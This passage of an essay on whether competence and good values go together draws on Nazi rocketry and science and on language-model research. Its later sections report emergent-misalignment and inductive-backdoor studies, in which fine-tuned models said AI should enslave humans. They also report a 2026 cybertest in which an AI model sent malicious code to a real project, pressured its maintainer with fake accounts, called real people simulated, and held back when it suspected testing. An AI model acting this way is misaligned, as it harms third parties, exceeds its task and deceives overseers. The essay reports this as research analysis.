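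Earlier rockets had been far smaller, and the team had to solve several problems to build one this size. The engine burned nearly nine tonnes of alcohol and liquid oxygen in about 65 seconds. To move that much liquid, the engineers broke down hydrogen peroxide into hot steam, which drove a turbine connected to the pumps. The flame was hot enough to melt the steel chamber around it, so they cooled the chamber by sending the alcohol through a gap in its double wall on the way to the burners and letting some seep through small holes to form a film on the inside.

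Steering was just as hard, because fins have little effect on a rocket that has barely left the ground. Gyroscopes detected when the V-2 was tilting away from its planned course, and motors turned four graphite vanes in the exhaust to push it back. Another instrument calculated the rocket's speed from its acceleration and shut off the engine at the right moment. The rocket then coasted like a thrown stone. Its range grew roughly with the square of its speed at shut-off, so a 1% error in speed moved the impact of a 300-kilometre shot by about six kilometres. The V-2 could hit a large city but nothing much smaller.

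The V-2 first flew successfully on 3 October 1942, when it travelled about 190 kilometres and rose to the edge of space. From September 1944 the German army fired more than 3,000 of them, mostly at London and Antwerp. The rocket arrived faster than sound, so nobody could hear it coming.

### The prisoners at Dora

In August 1943 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, and the government moved rocket production into tunnels under a hill near Nordhausen, in central Germany. The SS sent prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp to enlarge the tunnels and install the machinery. Thousands of them slept underground through the first winter, amid dust and the noise of blasting. They had hardly any water for washing and used cut-open barrels as toilets. Several thousand had died by the spring of 1944. The SS sent others, who were by then too weak to work, to die in other camps.

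The camp, called Dora and later Mittelbau-Dora, eventually had dozens of subcamps. Prisoners assembled the rockets alongside German civilian engineers and foremen. When the SS suspected sabotage, it hanged prisoners, sometimes from a crane above the assembly line, and made the others walk past the bodies.

About 60,000 prisoners passed through Mittelbau-Dora and its subcamps, and about 20,000 of them died. V-2 strikes are usually estimated to have killed about 5,000 people, some 2,700 of them in Britain. Not all of the camp deaths were due to the V-2, because many prisoners dug tunnels for other factories or built other weapons. But even if only half were, making the rocket killed about twice as many people as firing it. Some estimates put the deaths from strikes as high as 9,000, which would make the two figures nearly equal. Either ratio is unusual for a weapon, and it means that the engineers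 could see many of the V-2's victims at their own factory.

### Von Braun and Rudolph

Arthur Rudolph, the engineer in charge of production, had recommended using prisoners before anyone thought of moving to the tunnels. In April 1943 he visited an aircraft factory north of Berlin that used labour from the Sachsenhausen camp. He wrote a favourable report and proposed the same system for the rocket factory at Peenemünde, where the first prisoners arrived that June. The report is important because it shows that in this case an engineer asked for prisoners, whereas engineers later tended to say that the SS, which controlled the camps, had forced slave labour on them. Rudolph then became production director in the tunnels, where he worked close to the prisoners every day.

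Von Braun worked mainly at Peenemünde but visited the tunnels many times. He had joined the Nazi party in 1937 and the SS in 1940, and he later said that refusing would have meant giving up his work. In May 1944 he attended a meeting in Rudolph's office where the managers discussed bringing in 1,800 more skilled workers from France as prisoners. In a letter of 15 August 1944, he wrote that he had gone to Buchenwald himself to look for prisoners with technical skills and had arranged their transfer with the commandant.

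Some evidence is in von Braun's favor. In March 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested him, partly for saying he cared more about space travel than about weapons, and held him for about two weeks. The arrest gave him good reason to be afraid of protesting. Charles Sadron, a French physicist imprisoned at Dora, remembered von Braun as courteous. Von Braun offered him a place in his laboratory, which Sadron refused. After the war von Braun admitted that conditions in the tunnels had been appalling, but denied he had ever seen a prisoner beaten or killed. A few survivors said he had, and historians have not been able to settle the matter.

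Von Braun is evidence about competence and values even if those accusations are false. The letter shows that he knew where the workers came from. He had also seen how they lived and helped to choose some of them. Nothing suggests that he wanted them to suffer, or that he accepted slave labour because of a theory about race. He wanted to build rockets, and he did not let the prisoners' treatment stop him. False belief fits him worst of the three explanations for a grievous moral view.

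After the war the United States brought both men to America. Von Braun led the design of the Saturn V rocket, which took astronauts to the Moon, and Rudolph managed the project. In 1983, after the Justice Department investigated his time at Dora, Rudolph agreed to leave the country and give up his citizenship. West German prosecutors also investigated him but did not charge him. Both men kept their skills when they changed governments, and used them for a purpose that most people admire. They no longer had slave labourers available, so we can't tell from their later careers whether their values had changed.

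### Speer's unpolitical task

Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, became armaments minister in February 1942 and was soon responsible for supplying workers to the whole war industry. According to Czech and colleagues, a quarter of the workforce in Germany in 1944 were forced labourers. Speer visited the tunnels at Dora in December 1943, during the worst months. A week later he wrote to Hans Kammler, the SS general in charge of the building work, to congratulate him on finishing it so quickly. Speer also had barracks built for the prisoners, and later said that the conditions had shocked him.

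In 1944 Speer told Hitler in a memorandum that "the task I have to fulfill is an unpolitical one". An essay in The New Atlantis sets this beside a passage from his memoirs in which he admits that he took advantage of the same attitude in his engineers. He wrote that they felt no scruples about their work because technology seemed morally neutral to them.

Speer wrote his memoirs partly to repair his reputation, and it suited him to seem like a blinkered technician. Historians have also caught him in several lies, so his account of his own mind deserves little trust. But other evidence supports what he says about his priorities. Even when defending himself at Nuremberg, he treated forced labourers' hunger as a problem of output, claiming he had wanted them to eat properly because hungry workers make more mistakes.

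The claim that technology is neutral is partly true. A pump that feeds a rocket engine works equally well under a warhead or a spacecraft, and a person can know how to build one without knowing what it should be used for. But Speer and the engineers at Dora also made many decisions that weren't technical, such as how many prisoners to ask for and how soon the rockets had to be ready, and they could see what happened to the prisoners as a result.

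## What Nazi policy cost German science, and whether it decided the war

Germany lost the war despite the efforts of Speer and the rocket engineers. In March 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson called this defeat perhaps his best reason for optimism. He grants that competence and bad values can go together but doubts that they do so easily.

Aaronson concedes that some Nazis had doctorates and prestigious chairs, but says that most of them were "mediocrities, second-raters full of resentment" towards better scientists, such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, who found Hitler's ideas contemptible. The Allies had John von Neumann, Enrico Fermi, Alan Turing and many others, who built fearsome weapons and broke the Axis codes. He thinks that able and thoughtful people gathered on the Allied side partly because it was more moral, and that this helped the Allies win. He therefore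 sees the war as an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis, which the thesis failed.

"Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Aaronson says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If two directions are 90 degrees apart, walking along one gets you nowhere along the other, but if they are 80 degrees apart, every ten steps along the first also take you about 1.7 steps along the second. On this view, a mind that becomes much more competent will usually become somewhat better too, though with some effort it is still possible to have one without the other.

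Aaronson later became more worried about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about the book of that name, he urged governments to be more cautious and said he did not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in practice. In a comment, he explained that the human version of this orthogonality thesis would mean that having a PhD does not make anyone less likely to become a Nazi. He was still sceptical of strong forms of the thesis.

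### How able were the Nazis?

Many leading Nazis had doctorates. On 20 January 1942, 15 officials met at a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Jasch and Kreutzmüller write in *The Participants* that ten of them had been to university and eight held doctorates, though a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today.

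The Einsatzgruppen had similar commanders. These SS units shot hundreds of thousands of Jews, Communists and others during the campaign against the Soviet Union, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Otto Rasch, whose unit took part in murdering more than 33,000 Jews in two days at Babi Yar in Kyiv, held two doctorates. Walter Blume, who led a smaller unit, had a doctorate in law from Erlangen, according to the judgment in Harvard Law School's archive of the trials. Otto Ohlendorf, whose men killed more than 90,000 people, had trained as an economist.

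The party also found support in universities. Nazi students took control of the national students' union in 1931, when the party had won only 18% of the vote at the last national election. But most students were young men from middle-class families, who may have leaned towards the Nazis anyway, so we can't tell what their education contributed to that support.

Aaronson could accept all this, since his claim is about first-rate minds and people can earn a law degree without one. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark are harder for him to explain. Lenard won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905 for his work on cathode rays, and Stark won it in 1919, partly for discovering that an electric field splits the lines in an atom's spectrum. Both publicly supported Hitler in 1924, nine years before he took power. They were bitter that newer physics had, as they saw it, pushed them aside, which fits half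 of Aaronson's description, but they had done excellent work before that.

Aaronson names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions to his rule. In 1925 they and Max Born worked out the first complete version of quantum mechanics. Jordan joined the Nazi party in 1933, the year Born lost his post because of his Jewish ancestry. Heisenberg never joined, but he stayed in Germany and worked on its wartime uranium project.

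There were more exceptions in mathematics. Ludwig Bieberbach, who posed a famous problem in 1916 that took almost 70 years to solve, campaigned for a racially "German" mathematics. In 1933 Oswald Teichmüller, aged 20, led a student boycott of the Jewish mathematician Edmund Landau's lectures at Göttingen. He then developed Teichmüller theory, a theory of curved surfaces that mathematicians still use. He died on the eastern front in 1943.

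As with the imaginary surgeons, we can't settle the matter from a few names. We would need to know what share of the best German scientists supported the Nazis, and what share of the rest did. A fair comparison must also leave out anyone the party would have refused. Many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish or had Jewish parents, so they could not have become Nazis whatever their values. Fermi was not Jewish, and he joined Italy's Fascist party in 1929. He left the country in 1938, after new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife.

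The Nuremberg defendants took an intelligence test in 1945 while awaiting trial. The Vintage News (2016) reports that 21 of them took a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, a standard American test, and averaged 128. Only about 2% of the population scored that high. The banker Hjalmar Schacht scored highest, at 143, and Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, scored lowest, at 106.

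The scores are rough, because the test's designers had set its scale using Americans and the defendants took it in prison cells. The Paris Review describes them as bored and eager to talk to Douglas Kelley, the American psychiatrist who examined them. Even so, the results rule out stupidity as the explanation for what these men did. The scores don't show that intelligence and cruelty are unrelated, because people who run banks, ministries and navies probably score well in any country, and nobody tested the Allied leaders for comparison. According to Jewish Currents, Kelley thought the defendants were ordinary men shaped by their surroundings, "similar to many top executives".

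The verdicts give Aaronson a little support. In the scores listed by History Room (2021), the three men whom the court acquitted averaged 136, the seven it imprisoned 128, and the 11 it condemned to death 126. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. Clever defendants may also have been better at defending themselves, as Speer was. The second-highest score, 141, belonged to Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported more than 100,000 Jews from there.

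### The dismissals of 1933

Aaronson's claim that Germany lost some of its ablest people because of Nazi values is better supported. On 7 April 1933, the new government passed a law to remove Jews and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Having one Jewish grandparent was enough to fall under the law. A 1937 study counted 1,111 dismissals by the end of 1934, about 15% of the country's 7,266 university researchers, although Jews were about 0.7% of the population.

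Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, calculated that Germany lost 13.6% of its physicists, 13.1% of its chemists and 18.3% of its mathematicians. Those who left were often the best in their fields, and included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. The law at first exempted those who had fought at the front in the First World War or held their posts since 1914, but many of them left anyway. One of them, the chemist Fritz Haber, who had directed Germany's gas warfare in that war, resigned rather than dismiss his Jewish staff.

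The economist Fabian Waldinger studied how much the dismissals harmed the scientists who stayed. The effect of colleagues on a scientist's work is usually hard to measure, because good scientists tend to choose good departments and might have done just as well elsewhere. But the government dismissed people for their ancestry and politics, and some departments lost more than half their staff while others lost nobody. This let Waldinger compare how output changed after 1933 in the two kinds of department. His data cover all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who taught at Germany's 33 universities between 1925 and 1938.

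Surprisingly, scientists who lost colleagues in their own department did not become less productive than scientists elsewhere. But losing a co-author, even one at another university, lowered a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry if the two had published together in the previous four years.

Students suffered too. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed people who took PhDs in mathematics and measured the quality of each department by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. A fall of one standard deviation in quality is roughly the drop from a department better than five-sixths of the others to an average one. A fall of that size made a student 13 percentage points less likely to publish a dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely ever to become a full professor. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by about six,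 when the average was about 11.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings to later Allied bombing. It found that losing 10% of a department's scientific talent reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of losing 10% of its facilities. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists still produced less in the long run, mainly because the people they hired afterwards were not as good.

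These were serious losses, and the Nazis inflicted them on their own country because of their values. But Germany still had more than four-fifths of its physicists. Waldinger also cites careful quantitative studies that found the dismissals contributed only slightly to America overtaking Germany in science.

### What the refugees brought to America

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) measured part of what the United States gained from the scientists Germany drove out in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*. They focused on chemistry because chemists usually patent their inventions, whereas much of the physicists' work was secret. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria, 93 lost their posts between 1933 and 1941, and 26 of these went to work in the United States.

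Moser and colleagues sorted American patents into 166 fields in which German or Austrian chemists had been active. In 60 of these, at least one of the émigrés had a patent. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% more in those 60 fields than in the other 106. The émigrés may have moved into fields that were about to grow, so the researchers also made an estimate using only the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody could have chosen them with America in mind. The estimate then rose to 71%. It fell most when they allowed for trends already under way before the émigrés arrived, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

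Established American inventors did not become more productive. Most of the growth came from people new to these fields, who had usually never patented in any of the 166 before. Patenting stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

It is less clear that America attracted these people by being more moral. Germany had driven them out, and they went wherever they could get in. After war broke out, the United States demanded such large financial guarantees that barely one in ten of the Jews on its waiting lists could qualify. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, one of the founders of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. America gained from being much less antisemitic than Germany, but its own antisemitism kept it from gaining more.

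### The short life of "German Physics"

Lenard and Stark led a small movement called "German Physics", which wanted to drive Jews out of physics and rejected relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish inventions. In 1937 an SS newspaper called Heisenberg a "white Jew" for defending Einstein's theories, and two years later the movement got an opponent of relativity appointed to a famous professorship in Munich.

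The "German Physics" movement made little further progress. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, cleared Heisenberg in 1938, and in a 1940 debate the movement's supporters had to accept that relativity was an established part of physics. Waldinger reports a consensus among historians that the movement never strongly influenced other physicists.

This episode fits well with Yudkowsky's argument that events correct beliefs but not goals. The government was at war and needed physics that worked, so within a few years it stopped indulging a false theory. It did not reinstate the dismissed physicists, though their work was just as useful, because that would have meant changing its values.

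### What won the war

Even if Nazi values damaged German science, the damage may not have decided the war. The atomic bomb looks like the best example for Aaronson, since refugees such as Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe were central to the project that built it. But Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, and the bomb was used only against Japan. It would have mattered in the war against Germany if Germany had held out longer.

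Codebreaking helped to defeat Germany. Polish mathematicians first broke the German army's Enigma cipher in 1932, and the British built on their work at Bletchley Park, where Turing and his colleagues read messages that helped convoys avoid submarines. Harry Hinsley, who worked there and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, thought that codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years. That doesn't show that it decided who won, and the German navy was also reading the British convoy cipher for much of 1942 and early 1943. Most of the staff at Bletchley worked for Britain because they were British, not because they had compared the two sides and chosen the better one.

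The largest problem for the argument is the Soviet Union, which won even though, as Waldinger notes, its government also purged thousands of scientists. Roughly three-quarters of German military deaths occurred on the eastern front, and about 27 million Soviet people died. One reader pointed out under Aaronson's post that the Red Army did by far the bulk of the fighting against the Nazis, on behalf of a dictatorship that constantly purged its intellectuals. Stalin's police shot about 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938 alone.

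The Allies could also make far more weapons. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 aircraft and Germany about 40,000. The Americans had more people, much more oil, and factories that no German bomber could reach. Freedom had plausibly helped to make America rich, but the Soviet Union, which was neither rich nor free, built several times as many tanks as Germany in 1942.

Luck and bad decisions mattered as well. In the summer of 1940, after Germany had conquered France in six weeks, anyone who treated the war as a test of values would have concluded that the worse side was winning. Hitler then invaded the Soviet Union without having defeated Britain, and in December 1941 he declared war on the United States. Dictators may be prone to such mistakes because few people dare to contradict them. Yet Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, kept the country out of the war and stayed in power until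 he died in 1975.

### How much one war can show

Suppose the more moral side wins 70% of major wars if good values help, and 50% if they make no difference. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing the more moral side win once, raise their estimate of the chance that values help from 50% to only about 58% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5)). Ten such wins in a row would raise it to about 97%, but the Second World War counts only once, however many countries fought in it.

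The tendency claim is about whether growing competence improves values, but Aaronson's test measures something slightly different. If the Allies won because better values attracted better scientists, then good values increase competence, rather than the reverse. Competence and good values could still go together over time if decent societies kept defeating cruel ones, but that would not make any one cruel society kinder as its science improved. German engineers learned a great deal about rockets between 1933 and 1945, while their government went from dismissing Jews from their jobs to murdering them.

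Only some Nazi crimes plainly harmed the war effort. The German army let about two million captured Soviet soldiers die by early 1942, mostly of hunger, disease and exposure, just as German industry was running short of workers. The state also lost people it could have used when it dismissed Jewish physicists. Other crimes, such as killing psychiatric patients and using forced labour, did the regime little harm or even helped it.

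A government could have been just as cruel as the Nazis while wasting fewer useful people. Stalin's came closer to this. In 1938 his police arrested the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev, tortured him and sent him to a labour camp in the far east of Siberia. When they realised they needed engineers, they moved him to a prison where inmates designed aircraft, and he worked as a prisoner until 1944. In 1957 he launched the first satellite for the same state.

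## Experiments on language models: old texts and altered values

Researchers can train a language model several times, changing only the text it learns from or the training it gets afterwards. In principle, this lets them vary competence and values separately, which historians cannot do with past events such as the Second World War.

### Models trained only on old text

A period model is a language model pretrained only on text written before a set date. One of the largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Its developers stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

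To make talkie hold a conversation, the team trained it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it further to give answers that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated highly. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

The team also trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The two did about equally well on basic language and number tests, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap. After seeing some examples, talkie could even write very short computer programs. In one case it was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

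In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. They also tried to keep modern influence out of the later training by using only answers whose words all came from a passage of the period, apart from a short list of common words such as "the".

Luo and colleagues compared both period models with two modern ones on three tests. The first uses school science questions. In the second, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and the third uses a selection of those scenes rewritten in older English. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

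| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | School science (%) | Everyday scenes (%) | Scenes in older English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Wording explains some of the gap, since talkie nearly matched Qwen3-4B when the scenes were in older English. But Qwen3-4B is a very small model by 2026 standards. In a quiz on historical events from before their cutoff dates, talkie gave the right year and some further correct detail for 34.5% of the events, and the better version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. Models like these are not highly competent in the way that Athens or Germany was.

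### Moral verdicts from before 1931

Luo and colleagues report no moral judgments by TypewriterLM. The best evidence on talkie's moral judgments comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which turned 12 questions from old opinion polls into unfinished sentences. One question, from a 1936 poll, asked whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her. The model completed each sentence with a one-word verdict and then gave a reason. The researchers ran each sentence 25 times and chose an answer from the side the model usually took.

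talkie called the death penalty for murder justifiable, because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". It also called spanking a child who misbehaves justifiable, because this "prevents him from doing worse", although its verdicts on that question were divided. Marriage between a man and a woman of different races was "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

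Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 items. This probably exaggerates how much they disagree in general, because the researchers deliberately chose contested subjects, such as contraception, abortion, same-sex relations and women in high office. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of its first 300 answers, so the researchers made it choose one. To check talkie, they compared its verdicts on eight of the items with the oldest available polls, and it matched the majority on five. Those polls began only in the mid-1930s, and some of the questions date from the 1960s, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed since 1930.

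Yakura and colleagues mainly wanted to know how talkie's answers would affect people. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predict that model's verdicts on four of the items. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people at different times valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Ratings of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked with talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked with GPT-5.5.

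The ratings are evidence about the participants rather than about talkie or the 1920s. Some of the conversations are more revealing, because in them participants often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups as though it did not apply to them, a complaint Thomas Jefferson's readers could also have made about him.

A Polish project found cruder prejudice. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three models from scratch on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918. Given the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest produced something like a population report. It gave the number of foreign Jews in the province as about 700,000, and a few lines later gave 82,000 as the number of Jews who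 had once lived in the whole province.

Those opening words invite antisemitism, so Kocur also tried 2,577 neutral openings on the largest model. About 12% of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. He read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Five modern AI models judged nearly all of the continuations that mentioned a group, and rated between 6.3% and 39.9% of them as prejudiced, depending on the model.

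These results bear out Heylighen's point that a model absorbs the values of the people who wrote its training text. In this case, those values include some that most people now reject. The results only weakly support the possibility claim, because the models aren't very competent and it is doubtful that they have goals. A model can complete a sentence about marriage without trying to prevent a marriage.

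The contrast between talkie and GPT-5.5 is even weaker evidence about the tendency claim. GPT-5.5 is far more capable, but it was also trained on different text and had different training afterwards. Any of these differences could explain why its verdicts are closer to those of most people today.

### What distorts a period model

Some text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. talkie reproduces some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An early version of TypewriterLM, whose training text was supposed to end in 1913, generated text saying that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. Luo and colleagues traced this to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The library catalogue had dated the volumes to 1789, the year the series began, so the filter let in volumes from the 1960s or later. They warn that moral views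 from after the cutoff are harder to detect than facts, because they can't be found by looking for a date. If a period model condemned segregation, it might have learned to do so from misdated text like this.

Post-training can also bring in modern views. Levine and colleagues admit that using Claude as a judge inevitably shaped talkie's behaviour. After this training, a smaller version wrote in numbered lists, like an article on a website. It is unclear how much this affected the verdicts on marriage and punishment, because Yakura and colleagues say in one place that the talkie they used was instruction-tuned and in another that it was not. Leaks and modern judges would both tend to make a period model sound more modern, so without them talkie's verdicts might have differed even more from GPT-5.5's.

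Transcription errors make the models less capable. Most old books and newspapers are transcribed from scanned images by software, often badly. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on this raw text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Kocur tried to correct 20 passages by hand and gave up on nine, mostly because the software had mixed up columns or run separate articles together. The models' small size adds to the problem, because when a small model contradicts itself about the number of Jews in Galicia, it is hard to say what view it has learned, if any.

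The surviving text also comes mostly from educated people who could get their writing printed. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text came from Harvard's library, and four-fifths of Kocur's came from the digital library of one Polish university. Few American slaves could read, so slaveholders and their allies left far more writing than slaves did. Yakura and colleagues therefore warn against treating talkie as a typical person of 1930. Its output on interracial marriage, for example, mostly reflects the views of people outside such marriages.

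### Later training that changes a model's values

A cheaper way to get a model with old-fashioned views is to start from a modern one. For *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu and colleagues further trained copies of Meta's Llama 3 models on text from each of nine centuries, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They wanted to test methods for keeping an AI system's values in step with moral progress. The copies were more capable than any model trained on medieval text alone could be, but they had already been trained on a great deal of modern web text, so a modern moral judgment from one of them could be left over from that earlier training.

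Changing a model's values can take much less text than this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave answers hostile to human interests about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The harmful answers also did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

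Other researchers soon produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, in more models and with other kinds of bad advice. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got hostile answers up to 40% of the time from models whose answers were more than 99% coherent. These models were plainly not broken, although a model could stay coherent after losing some of its skill at science or programming. A team at OpenAI also found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore an affected model's normal behaviour.

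Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that a model trained to give outdated names for birds often behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. When asked about recent inventions, for example, it named the electric telegraph. It also expressed nineteenth-century opinions, sometimes as its own. In another experiment, a model trained on individually harmless details from Hitler's life began to answer as Hitler and became hostile more generally.

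Probably the model had learned from its original text how people of many periods and opinions write, and training on a list of bird names made it take on one of these roles. When it gave old-fashioned answers, it probably still had its knowledge of the twentieth century but was not using it, whereas talkie has hardly any knowledge of later events to draw on.

Emergent misalignment is better evidence for the possibility claim than the period models. It is close to a comparison of two people with the same education and different values, because the altered copy starts with all of the original's knowledge and receives only a little more training. The main weakness is that many of the hostile answers are only statements, such as that AI should enslave humans, and don't show that the model would pursue such a goal over a long task.

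The evidence for the tendency claim is mixed. In the original study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of the more capable open models, so greater ability did not protect a model from it. But the researchers caused the change deliberately, so the study can't show which way values drift when a model simply becomes more capable. An optimist could also take some comfort from how the effect spreads, because if training in one kind of bad conduct encourages other kinds, training in one kind of good conduct may encourage other kinds of good conduct.

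### Attacking after judging the attack harmful

A security test that went wrong provides better evidence about conduct. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.

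In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

During that run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" who belonged to the exercise. If it attacked only because of this false belief, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using a simulation without internet access. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then had Mythos 5 continue from the altered summary, and separately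 asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four added statements about who would be hurt, the model's responses more often than not stated that attacking would do harm and was outside the task. With 16, the model still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap, all of them Anthropic's.

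The models write out their reasoning before they act, so the researchers could check whether that reasoning addressed the harm. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Often the model then claimed that the people or the setting were simulated.

Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments for the claim that the software project's maintainer was simulated than any other model tested. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from it that the maintainer must be an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. All the arguments that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the claim, whereas honest mistakes would probably have supported each side some of the time. Southern newspapers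 were just as one-sided when they welcomed a weak defence of 1840 census figures that suited them.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence that the model knowingly did wrong. First, the answers and the attacks came from separate runs. A model that answers a question correctly when asked may never consider it in the middle of a long task. Second, the later experiments were simulations, so a model that suspected this was correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part because it suspected a simulation too often. Neither weakness excuses what the model did in the original run, where the maintainer was a real person.

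Mythos 5 is strong evidence for the possibility claim. It was capable enough to plan and carry out a complicated attack, and could usually recognise the harm when asked. It resembles Dung's imagined agent that writes excellent ethics papers and remains unmoved by them. Like von Braun, it was trying to complete a project and gave too little weight to the harm to others. Nothing suggests hurting the maintainer was its aim.

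One newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in this experiment. This may be evidence against the tendency claim, but Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement may be partly due to Opus 5.5 suspecting more often that someone was testing its alignment, since models that suspected this generally held back. We can't tell from such a test how it would behave if it were sure that nobody was checking. Even a real improvement might have come from better safety training rather than greater ability.

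### What larger period models could test

To test the tendency claim directly, researchers would need to make a model more capable without giving it more modern text or more safety training. They could do this by training a series of period models, from small to very large, on the same text from before 1931, then giving them all the same later training and asking them the same moral questions. It would count against the tendency claim if the larger models increasingly rejected the prejudices in their text, and in its favour if they only defended those prejudices more skilfully, as Josiah Nott did.

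In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to train a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed. Developers might make the model more capable with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, which would teach it very little about morality.

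A larger model is better at predicting all of its text, including the work of the minority of writers who opposed the prejudices of their time, so it might continue a planter's letter like a planter and a speech by Frederick Douglass like Douglass, without preferring either. Researchers would have to look at how the model behaves after post-training, when it answers in one consistent voice and can carry out tasks. That post-training would also have to avoid modern judges, and Levine and colleagues hope to use period models instead.

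Period models could also help to separate factual errors from moral ones. Researchers could give a model trained on text up to 1843 the census figures on insanity that Calhoun used, then ask it about the figures and about emancipation before and after showing it Jarvis's corrections. If its answers about the figures changed but its answers about emancipation did not, its defence of slavery would not have depended on false beliefs about insanity. There may be too little text from before 1843 to train a good model, but the same method would work with a later cutoff and a different error.

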